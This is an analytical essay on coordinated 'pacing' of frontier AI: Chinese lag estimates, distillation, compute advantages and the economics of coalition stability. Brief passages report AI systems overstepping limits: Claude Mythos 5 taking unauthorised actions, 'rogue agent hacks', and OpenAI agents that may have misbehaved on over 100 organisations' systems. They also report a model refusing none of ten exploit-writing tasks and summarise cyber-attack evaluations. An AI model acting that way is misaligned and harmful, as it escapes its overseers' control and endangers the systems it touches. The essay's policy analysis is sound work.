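In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that American restrictions on chips and distillation were delaying flagship models at Zhipu and DeepSeek. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. A developer's newest model is, on average, half a release interval old, so doubling the interval would by itself add about three months to the average lag. Ahmed's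 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

Amodei estimated in November that the lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. This fits CAISI's results and the stricter readings of Epoch's data, but is hard to reconcile with the Artificial Analysis figures for July. Amodei can compare Chinese models with unreleased Anthropic models, which outside evaluators usually cannot do. He also favours export controls, and the case for them is stronger if there is a lead worth protecting.

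### What the scores leave out

Public scores cover only the models that evaluators can test. Some Anthropic staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and in June released Fable 5, probably a smaller model derived from it. In mid-April Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.7, ranked third on Epoch's index, at a level Google had passed two months earlier. Yet scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored 161, more than any public model at the time.

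If the leaders hold back their models for three months and Moonshot releases its own immediately, a measured lag of five months is really eight. A coalition seeking a six-month delay would then not need Moonshot to join. Among the American companies, unreleased models make the count less certain in both directions. A company that looks four months behind may be level with the leader, and a new laboratory that has released very little may be closer than outside observers know.

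Most published lags also measure how long a follower took to match an old model, whereas the delay formula needs the time it will take to match the newest one. The two differ when the leader is speeding up. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first measure. But scaling01 projects from the trend in Chinese scores up to July that Chinese developers will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. A coalition of all the American companies might therefore gain twice the delay that the usual figures suggest, provided outsiders keep to their trend while the leaders wait. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) doubt that today's gap is a good guide to how outsiders would progress while the leaders wait, because Chinese developers owe part of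 their progress to American models and chips.

Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer than it is. Once a test is too easy, everyone does well on it. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by using data that resembles them, and Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. The choice of measure greatly affects how many developers must join. By its own figures, DeepSeek was two months behind in April, so a three-month delay would have required its agreement, but by CAISI's figures even a coalition seeking a seven-month delay could have left it out.

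The lag also varies by field. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyberattack skills, where it matched Opus 4.6. Kimi K3, by contrast, was further behind in cyberattack skills than overall. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

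Moonshot's Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing low-level code for AI chips, which speeds up AI research. A coalition could have delayed advanced cyberattack skills for some time without Moonshot, but would have needed Moonshot from the start to hold back this kind of research skill.

The cyber results also show that safeguards can stop protecting the public within months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with safeguards in February. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 offered similar cyber skills and refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI set. At that level of ability, the leaders' safeguards had protected the public for about four months.

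### The developers within three, six and twelve months

The evidence supports ranges rather than exact counts for late 2026. For each length of delay, the table lists the developers a coalition would probably need and those it might need. Each row includes the probable members from the rows above.

| Window | Probably inside | Possibly inside | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Meta, SpaceXAI | 3 to 5 |
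| 6 months | Meta, SpaceXAI | Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu | 5 to 8 |
| 12 months | Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, Alibaba, StepFun | DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, Mistral, Amazon, Microsoft | 10 to 16 |

The first three names are the safest. OpenAI and Google both released models in mid-November that rank just behind Anthropic's best.

Meta and SpaceXAI are harder to place. Meta's Muse Spark was two to four months behind the leading models on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2026. SpaceXAI's Grok 4 was level with the leading models in July 2025, but that result is old, and neither company had a model in the top ten in December. The estimate that both are within six months of the leaders relies partly on Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

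MiniMax and Moonshot were tied at 47 points in December, with Alibaba, Zhipu and the start-up StepFun a few places below. The best of them could be five or nine months behind the leaders, depending on the measure. DeepSeek might have dropped out of even the 12-month window. Its lighter model in the December ranking was outside the top twenty, and V4 Pro only matched GPT-5, which was 16 months old by then. Mistral's Medium 3 was about eight months behind in May 2025. The case for the remaining developers in the last row rests more on their money and chips than on test results.

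The important step is from a six-month delay to a twelve-month one, because nearly all the additional developers that must join are Chinese. An all-American coalition can be enough for a delay of about six months, perhaps nine. A longer delay requires several Chinese companies, and signing up only the best of them would achieve little. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leaders with a changing group of dozens in China. The lead there changes hands quickly. CAISI named a Moonshot model as China's most capable in November 2025, and since then DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot again and MiniMax have each been at or near the top of at least one ranking.

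### How much delay is enough

Whether six to nine months is enough depends on how quickly safety research can progress. Amodei thinks another year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Lifland, for the AI Futures Project, thinks that would take many years. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the work.

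Which developers must join depends partly on how quickly delay reduces the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of delay halves the remaining risk. A nine-month delay by the American companies alone would then remove about 40 percent of it, and a two-year delay would remove 75 percent. If halving the risk takes five years instead, nine months would remove only 10 percent and two years only 24. Cutting the risk to a tenth would take a little over three years in the first case and nearly 17 in the second. The first case gives good reason to start with a domestic coalition and work on China later. In the second, a domestic coalition is useful mainly for gaining time to negotiate with China.

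Amodei's target is longer than the lead he describes, so American companies cannot achieve all of it unless China joins or falls further behind. If the export controls he favours lengthened China's lag to 18 months, an American coalition could achieve most of his target but would still fall far short of Lifland's.

The steps Anthropic has taken alone are much smaller. Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout the takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He estimates that the six-week postponement of Anthropic's next model causes a delay of two to three days, though he thinks his forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. These delays are much shorter than China's lag, so China's absence does not weaken them.

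Much of the dispute over who must join is about how long the delay has to be. Lifland would have much less need for China to join if he thought one year was enough. If Amodei thought ten years were necessary, his domestic law could provide only a small part of that delay.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to do first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is close to what Amodei proposes now.

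## What outsiders do when some developers slow down

The lags in the previous section come from a race in which no developer was holding back, and followers' speed will probably change if the leaders slow down. Followers may slow down too because they have less to copy, or speed up because they gain customers, money and chips. Either change could alter a coalition's delay by months.

### What followers take from the leaders

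Through distillation, followers can train their models on a stronger model's answers and use the stronger model to grade their own models' attempts at a task. Skilled people would otherwise have to do that grading.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

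MiniMax's switch suggests that it especially valued the newest model, which developers would withhold in a slowdown. But the figures measure how much these companies copied, not how much the copying helped them. DeepSeek was among China's best developers though it accounted for under 1 percent of the exchanges, so either a little well-chosen data helps a lot or DeepSeek gained very little from Claude. Anthropic also has a reason to stress how much Chinese companies take, because it wants tighter controls on China.

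The recent delays at several Chinese developers fit the idea that they had depended on American models, though nobody can yet separate the effect of the crackdown on distillation from that of the chip restrictions. Some of that dependence may therefore already be gone, since a developer that can no longer distil Claude has less to lose when Anthropic slows down.

Followers also use the leaders' research methods. Lifland and colleagues attribute much of China's progress to distillation and to algorithms discovered in America. They put the American lead at four to eight months but estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so it would progress at between a third and two thirds of its present speed. This is the researchers' judgement, and no halt has tested it.

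A halt would not slow followers immediately. The leaders' existing models would stay on sale, so a developer six months behind could keep distilling them until it came close to their level. After that, it would have to advance on its own. Followers would slow down sooner if the leaders also stopped releasing the models they had already trained.

Some kinds of restraint would give followers more to copy. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies spend a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25 percent, on safety research and publish the code and results. Publication discourages a company from using that compute for capability research, because its competitors would get the results without doing the work. Competitors outside the agreement would get them too. Lifland and colleagues would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities,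 and raise the share only if the arrangement worked.

A developer that lags behind could catch up overnight by stealing a model. According to Lifland and colleagues, American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain a superhuman model just after its American developer did. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason. Both argue that a slower pace could lengthen the lead if companies used the time to improve their security. A company that secures its servers before training a powerful model has much more to gain from a pause than one that trains the model first and keeps it on servers a state can break into.

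### What outsiders gain from restraint

A slowdown frees computing power that members had used for research, and they would most obviously use it to serve customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that a company may spend on capability research. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64 percent to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 percent to 51 percent.

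This keeps the company in business, but some of its customers may be outsiders. With more than two and a half times as much capacity to sell, it would probably lower its prices. An outsider could then cheaply buy AI labour for its own research and outputs to distil into its own models. The company could forbid both uses, but the 24,000 fraudulent accounts opened with Anthropic show how hard such a ban is to enforce.

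Waiting periods have a similar gap if a developer can't use a new model for its own AI research for 60 days but can sell it from the first day. Lifland and colleagues point out that such a rule would probably put models in public hands before their developers could use them for research, which they welcome because society would have longer to respond. But the public includes researchers at other AI developers, who could use the model in their work during the 60 days when its own developer could not. Amodei's proposal bars any use of the model to enhance future frontier models, which could cover customers too if the developer could identify them. Delaying the release as well would be simpler.

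Customers can switch suppliers quickly. According to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), spending on Google's models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models in one place, overtook spending on OpenAI's after Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so this example probably overstates how fast large corporate customers would move. Losing customers to an outsider matters less for delay than for profit, because the revenue speeds up the outsider's research only if it can use the money to get more chips and staff.

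Investors are already funding the kind of research that pacing would restrict. 商傳媒 reports that Recursive, a start-up working on self-improving AI, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. This shows where money could go if the leading companies stopped, though it is not leakage, because no slowdown pushed these investors out of those companies.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for slowing down a little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares in the company, which had gone public earlier in November, rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the postponement. The rise may have had another cause, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated that weekend. Investors might also react very differently to a company that stopped for a year.

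Researchers who want to build the most capable models may quit a company that stops building them, and researchers worried about safety may quit one that continues. The known departures from Anthropic were of the second kind. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, some of them because they thought it had brought the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, an employee who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A modest slowdown might help a company keep people like Coxon, but a long one might drive away many others, some of whom could found their own laboratories.

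### Adding speed to the formula

So far, the delay from a coalition has been the lag of its nearest outsider. To allow for a change of speed, let T be the number of months until the leader would have reached capability level L without any restraint. Outsider j would have taken T + lag_j months. Let r_j be its speed under the restraint divided by its speed before, so that r_j is 0.5 for an outsider that slows to half speed. Its arrival then shifts by

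c_j = (T + lag_j) × (1/r_j − 1),

and the coalition gains

delay(S) = the smallest value of (lag_j + c_j) among outsiders.

The new term c_j is positive if the outsider slows down, negative if it speeds up and zero if its pace doesn't change. In the estimate by Lifland and colleagues, the American companies halt where they are, so T is zero. If the follower is six months behind and moves at half speed, c is six months and the delay is twelve months.

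In the earlier example with invented developers, A, B and C are in the coalition. D is four months behind A, and E is five. A would have reached L in six months, so D would have needed ten.

First suppose that D has been distilling A's models and falls to 80 percent of its former speed without them. D then needs 12.5 months to reach L, so c is 2.5 months and D's lag rises to 6.5 months. But E has never distilled any models, so it keeps its former speed and reaches L after 11 months. The coalition's delay therefore grows only from 4 months to 5.

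Now suppose D hires some of A's researchers, wins some of its customers and works 25 percent faster. D then needs eight months instead of ten, so the delay falls from four months to two, whatever E does.

A coalition gets the full benefit of outsiders' dependence only if every outsider near the front depends on it, but a single outsider that gains from leakage is enough to shorten the delay. Chinese developers differ in how much they depend on American ones. Anthropic's figures show far more use of Claude by MiniMax than by DeepSeek, so an American halt might hurt MiniMax badly and barely affect DeepSeek.

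The change in D's speed also matters more when L is further away. To cancel the delay, D would have to work two thirds faster if L were six months off, but only one third faster if L were a year off. If D sped up by more than that, L would arrive earlier than in an open race unless the members noticed in time and resumed work.

### Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic argued against pausing alone in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). It said a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs. Anthropic said a credible slowdown required several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. It also said training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

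By then Anthropic had arguably ruled out unilateral restraint, yet over the following months it took several costly steps alone. In the summer, it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. It was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

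The measures Amodei announced on 30 November went further, and no incident had prompted them. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the company may extend the delay. The 14-day waiting period covers every model that advances the frontier. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this step as a way to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

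*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hold on releases will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, and that the company has already pushed back some launches. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some of the most senior capability leads, are following. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

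The transfers have no end date, so they may slow Anthropic more than the postponement does. The hold on releases affects followers most directly, because they cannot distil a model they have no access to.

Google sped up during the same weeks. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, and Hydrogen and Neon in mid-November. In an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement for much of the speedup. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI that helps scientists build its successors, rather than AI that works without them. Kavukcuoglu said that being at the frontier was the team's highest priority, though he added that people supervise the process throughout.

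OpenAI slowed down involuntarily in the autumn. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed it by weeks to months. The company had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems.

The autumn's events show how little one company can delay the frontier by itself when a close rival carries on at full speed. They don't show how rivals respond to restraint, because Google had released all four models before Amodei announced the postponement and so could hardly have been exploiting it.

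### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to assess several of these measures. It starts from the premise that AI is already speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an AI that fully automates AI research to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

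In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone than the two in Lifland's estimates.

| Measure | Who slows down | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
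| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Automation of nearly all office work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Companies under Amodei's proposed law | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Companies under Amodei's proposed law | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
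| 60-day wait | Companies under Amodei's proposed law | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | Companies that adopt the cap | "Intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians and depend on the assumptions given earlier. The 15 percent cap and the 60- to 90-day wait both start in January 2027.

The six-week postponement does so little because Anthropic's other research continues, building up a software overhang for when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity has a related weakness, and Pachocki himself lists progress outside pretraining among its problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing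 proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that a limit would be good but less effective than other kinds of pacing.

A waiting period achieves more because it affects each new generation of models, but Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days if Anthropic did no research during them, but it will do plenty, so the actual delay would be shorter.

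The modelled delays depend on the forecast of a fast takeoff. If AI speeds up research much less than the AI Futures Project expects, keeping the newest model out of research for 60 days will set a company back much less. Lifland and colleagues see this as an advantage of waiting periods, which slow development most when it is most dangerous and give people who doubt a fast takeoff less reason to object.

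Each delay in the table applies only to the developers that follow the rule, so Anthropic's 14-day wait could lose much of its effect if Google or OpenAI doesn't wait too. If every American frontier company waited 60 to 90 days, they would face less competition, because two to five months is shorter than most estimates of how far China lags behind.

The 15 percent cap is the first measure in the table for which China's absence matters a great deal. If Chinese developers trail by nine months and keep their speed, a cap on American companies gains nine months instead of twelve. If they need a year to catch up without American models to copy, the cap gains the full twelve months. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to establish a more durable agreement.

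### Nine times the compute

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is in chips. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. During a slowdown, companies would keep selling their existing models while running their research below full speed.

The first part of the argument is that pacing may not delay a developer. OpenAI lost weeks or months to accidents, and a steadier company might have avoided them and finished just as soon. This is a good reason for a company to be careful, and being careful may lower the risk of an accident. But if careful developers still reach L on the original date, the world has no extra time to prepare.

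A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that its research is therefore about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good, which means speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with under a third of its research compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Or it could use twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory, do research about 40 percent faster and extend its lead.

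On this reasoning, a deep cut in research need not use up the lead quickly. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, research on capabilities starts at 64 percent of a company's compute, so capping it at 15 percent would remove about three quarters of it. If the Chinese laboratory also began with 64 percent and had no cap, the American one would be about a tenth slower and would lose its lead over years. These numbers are rough, and Parrack's speed estimate assumes equally capable models, but they suggest an American slowdown could last longer than the few months implied by the lag alone.

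Abundant compute lets the United States slow down without falling behind, which weakens a common objection to starting without China. But if both countries move at China's speed, the capability still arrives no later than China would have reached it, so abundant compute cannot replace China's agreement.

Parrack also considers what happens if research never gets the expected boost and the two countries' models end up equally capable. The United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for every attacker. If China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. If three American laboratories each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15.

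Parrack raises three objections to this argument. The first is that China might pool its compute, while American companies could not because they compete with each other. An American laboratory with a quarter of its country's compute would then have 2.25 times as much as its Chinese rival, rather than 3.5 times as much. Parrack's figures partly answer this objection. To match a Chinese project that used half of China's compute, that laboratory would need only about 22 percent of its own. A laboratory with a tenth of America's compute would need more than half.

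His second objection is that export controls might fail. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would gain more than 20 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026 if nobody exported or smuggled chips to China, but that large exports could bring the ratio below 10. These ratios should not match Parrack's, because he compares the compute the two countries have rather than what they would gain from one year's chips. But they show that the American advantage depends heavily on what governments let chip makers sell.

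The third objection is that the United States might slow down too much and lose its lead by accident. In principle it could use its extra chips to speed up again, and it would have more AI workers in the meantime. But it would have to notice in time that it was losing its lead, and China might keep its best models secret. A company that has moved its best researchers and most of its chips to other work also cannot bring them all back in a week. A late start does more damage when AI is stronger, because a rival that has automated its research could extend its lead while the Americans were still reorganising. The compute argument is therefore much more convincing for a cap that leaves research running than for a complete halt.

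### Does one company's example move the others?

Anthropic's steps could still matter if other developers copied them, in the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for. He says that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also admits to a tension in the strategy, since a company has more influence on the others when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

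Embedded evaluators spread this way when Altman promised them for OpenAI within hours of Amodei's first essay. Slower development has not spread, and Google released four frontier models in the ten weeks after Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction.

Mowshowitz accepts that recruits can spread good practices but thinks their praise can be misleading. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic know they must fit its culture, so they may praise a safety practice whether or not it affected their choice of employer. Other companies would then overestimate the practice's importance. He thinks the result is usually good, but the same process could also spread a practice that looks impressive and achieves little.

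Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's idea of the top standard is still "woefully inadequate". If so, the benefit of persuading every rival to match it is small compared with the harm of making them all race faster. Amodei could reply that rivals would race even without Anthropic, and with weaker safeguards. No one can observe how much each rival would have done without Anthropic. But Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, which supports Mowshowitz's point about second place.

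The two men are partly talking about different aims. If the aim is safeguards, a good example can have lasting value even if only some companies follow it, because each company that does leaves fewer unsafe models for criminals to use. An example achieves little delay until the developers closest to the front have followed it, and Google, which is one of them, has not.

Rivals also need to know that a company has actually slowed down. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's compute went into capability research during its six-week postponement, or whether that share fell. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify each as capability research or other work, and publish independently audited totals. Competitors could then check whether a company had slowed down as it claimed, and decide whether to follow.

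## Why developers join, stay or leave

A coalition large enough to achieve its aim can still fail if a member does better by leaving. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters in July that slowing down as models become more capable is "in everyone's interest". But each company might gain most if the others slowed down and it did not. That would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Economists who have studied this problem in cartels and environmental treaties often find that only small coalitions hold together.

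### Cartels and treaties

In a cartel, firms agree to produce less so that the price rises. Firms outside the cartel get the higher price without cutting their own output, so they earn more than the members. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, asked whether such a cartel can last. For a cartel of k firms, let in(k) be the profit of each member and out(k) the profit of each outsider. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

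- Internal stability: in(k) ≥ out(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- External stability: out(k) ≥ in(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

A firm that leaves a cartel can sell more, but its extra output lowers the price, so leaving is not always profitable. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel always exists among a finite number of identical firms, but it may be small. In their worked example, it has exactly three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. They quote the economist George Stigler's observation that the promoter of a merger gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". Musk and Hassabis responded to Amodei's September essay in much the same way, with encouragement but not participation.

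*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies this reasoning to treaties, which no higher authority can enforce. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published an example based on Barrett's work, in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Without a treaty, each country gets a net benefit of 3,800. If three sign, each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that became the fourth signatory would get only 5,600, so it stays out. If all ten signed, each would get 20,000, but a country that then left would get 32,600. The stable treaty therefore has three members and achieves about 12 percent of the gain possible if all ten signed.

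Large treaties fail in this model because the signatories cannot punish a deserter severely. When one country leaves, the others reduce their own efforts only slightly, because reducing them further would hurt the countries that stayed.

Unlike countries, American developers have a government that can compel them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the Trump administration forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. The treaty model is therefore a better guide to a voluntary agreement, or one that includes China, than to a domestic law.

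### The smallest group worth forming

McEvoy and Stranlund's *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (2006) sets out a simpler version in which each participant either holds back or does not. Suppose there are seven developers. Each member loses 1 by holding back, and its restraint gives 0.4 to every developer, member or not. With s members, each member gets 0.4s − 1 and each outsider 0.4s.

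| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.8 | |

A coalition needs at least three members for them to gain from acting together. In a coalition of three, each member is pivotal, because if one left, the other two would each lose 0.2 by continuing. They would therefore give up too, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. A fourth developer gets 1.2 by staying out and only 0.6 by joining, so it stays out. A coalition of four would not last, because any member could leave and expect the other three to carry on.

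In general, the stable coalition is the smallest whole number of members that is at least the cost divided by the benefit, here 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, so three members. As McEvoy and Stranlund write, following Barrett, this means cooperation is greatest when it is needed least. If each member's restraint were worth 0.7 to each developer, two members would be enough, and the other five would stay out even though full membership would bring each developer 3.9. If it were worth only 0.15, all seven would have to join, and each would gain just 0.05.

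A second group can sometimes form alongside the first. Once three developers hold back, three of the remaining four could agree to do the same, on condition that their pact ends if any of them leaves. Each of these three would then get 1.4, up from 1.2. None would gain by leaving, because the other two would stop holding back and the one that left would get 1.2 again. An American group and a Chinese group could in principle support each other in this way without signing a common agreement.

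Thomas Schelling described the smallest worthwhile group two decades before Barrett. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling 1973) opens with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, though one of them said nobody would mind a rule requiring helmets. Schelling defined k as the smallest number of people who gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. They may resent the free riders, but they are better off than if they had all refused. In the seven-developer example k is 3, and larger groups are also worthwhile but not stable.

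Schelling also noticed that in some situations the number of outsiders matters more than the number of members. Ship owners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to share its cost. Whalers who want to preserve whales gain nothing by limiting their catch if enough others hunt freely. AI safety research is like the lighthouse in that it needs only enough contributors to fund it. Delaying AI development is more like limiting the whale catch, except that a single unrestrained developer near the front can defeat it.

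### Does being pivotal hold a member in?

In the simple model, every member contributes the same amount, but a delay depends on the developers near the front. In the earlier example of invented developers A to G, a six-month delay required A to E, and all five were pivotal.

A coalition could be firmer if one member's departure would lead the others to give up. Suppose every developer gains 2 from the delay and each of the five members loses 1 by holding back. While all five hold back, each is 1 better off, and F and G, which are outside the coalition, benefit without holding back. If B leaves, the delay shrinks to one month, so the other four have little reason to continue, and B loses what it had gained.

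A country that abandons a pollution treaty mainly saves the cost of its own cuts, but an AI developer that leaves a coalition may also overtake its rivals while they hold back. If that head start is worth 1.5 to B, B leaves. The coalition therefore holds only if its members care about the danger, or if the others would react so quickly that a defector would gain little.

Each pivotal member can also threaten to leave unless the others exempt its next model or accept a measure that favours it, and the coalition lasts only until its least committed member leaves. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of staying for the full term, and their decisions are independent, the chance that the coalition survives intact is 73 percent with three members, 59 percent with five and 35 percent with ten. A twelve-month delay probably requires about three times as many developers as a three-month one,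 so the longer agreement is much more fragile even if each developer is as likely to stay for twelve months as for three.

Restraint also hurts some developers more than others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for pacing. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the current order, so the leader gives up less than a follower that hoped to pass it. Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Under OpenAI's proposed ceiling on capability, the leader gives up more because it has to stop first. A company's choice between the two designs may therefore reflect its place in the race as well as its view of the danger.

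If the aim is to reduce accidents, the last members to join can be the easiest to persuade. In Gan's example of three laboratories, the first to adopt the common rule on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 14 percentage points, the second by 21 and the third by 34. Suppose each laboratory considers following the rule as bad as a 20-point rise in that chance. None would adopt it alone, but once one had, the other two would gain by joining, and once all three had joined, none would leave. Full membership and no coalition are therefore both stable, and the difficulty is getting the first laboratory to join.

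That result depends on the overall danger being high and on laboratories believing that it is. If a laboratory thought the chance of catastrophe was only 5 percent, even eliminating that risk would not justify a 20-point loss. Disagreement about the size of the danger may therefore deter a developer from joining more than a wish to free ride does.

### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between AI developers that cannot make agreements. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams' enmity e ranges from 0, if they do not mind who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's victory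 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins. The runner-up therefore does better by cutting corners whenever e × s is greater than Δ. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/e, so a team that is barely ahead can take almost no precautions.

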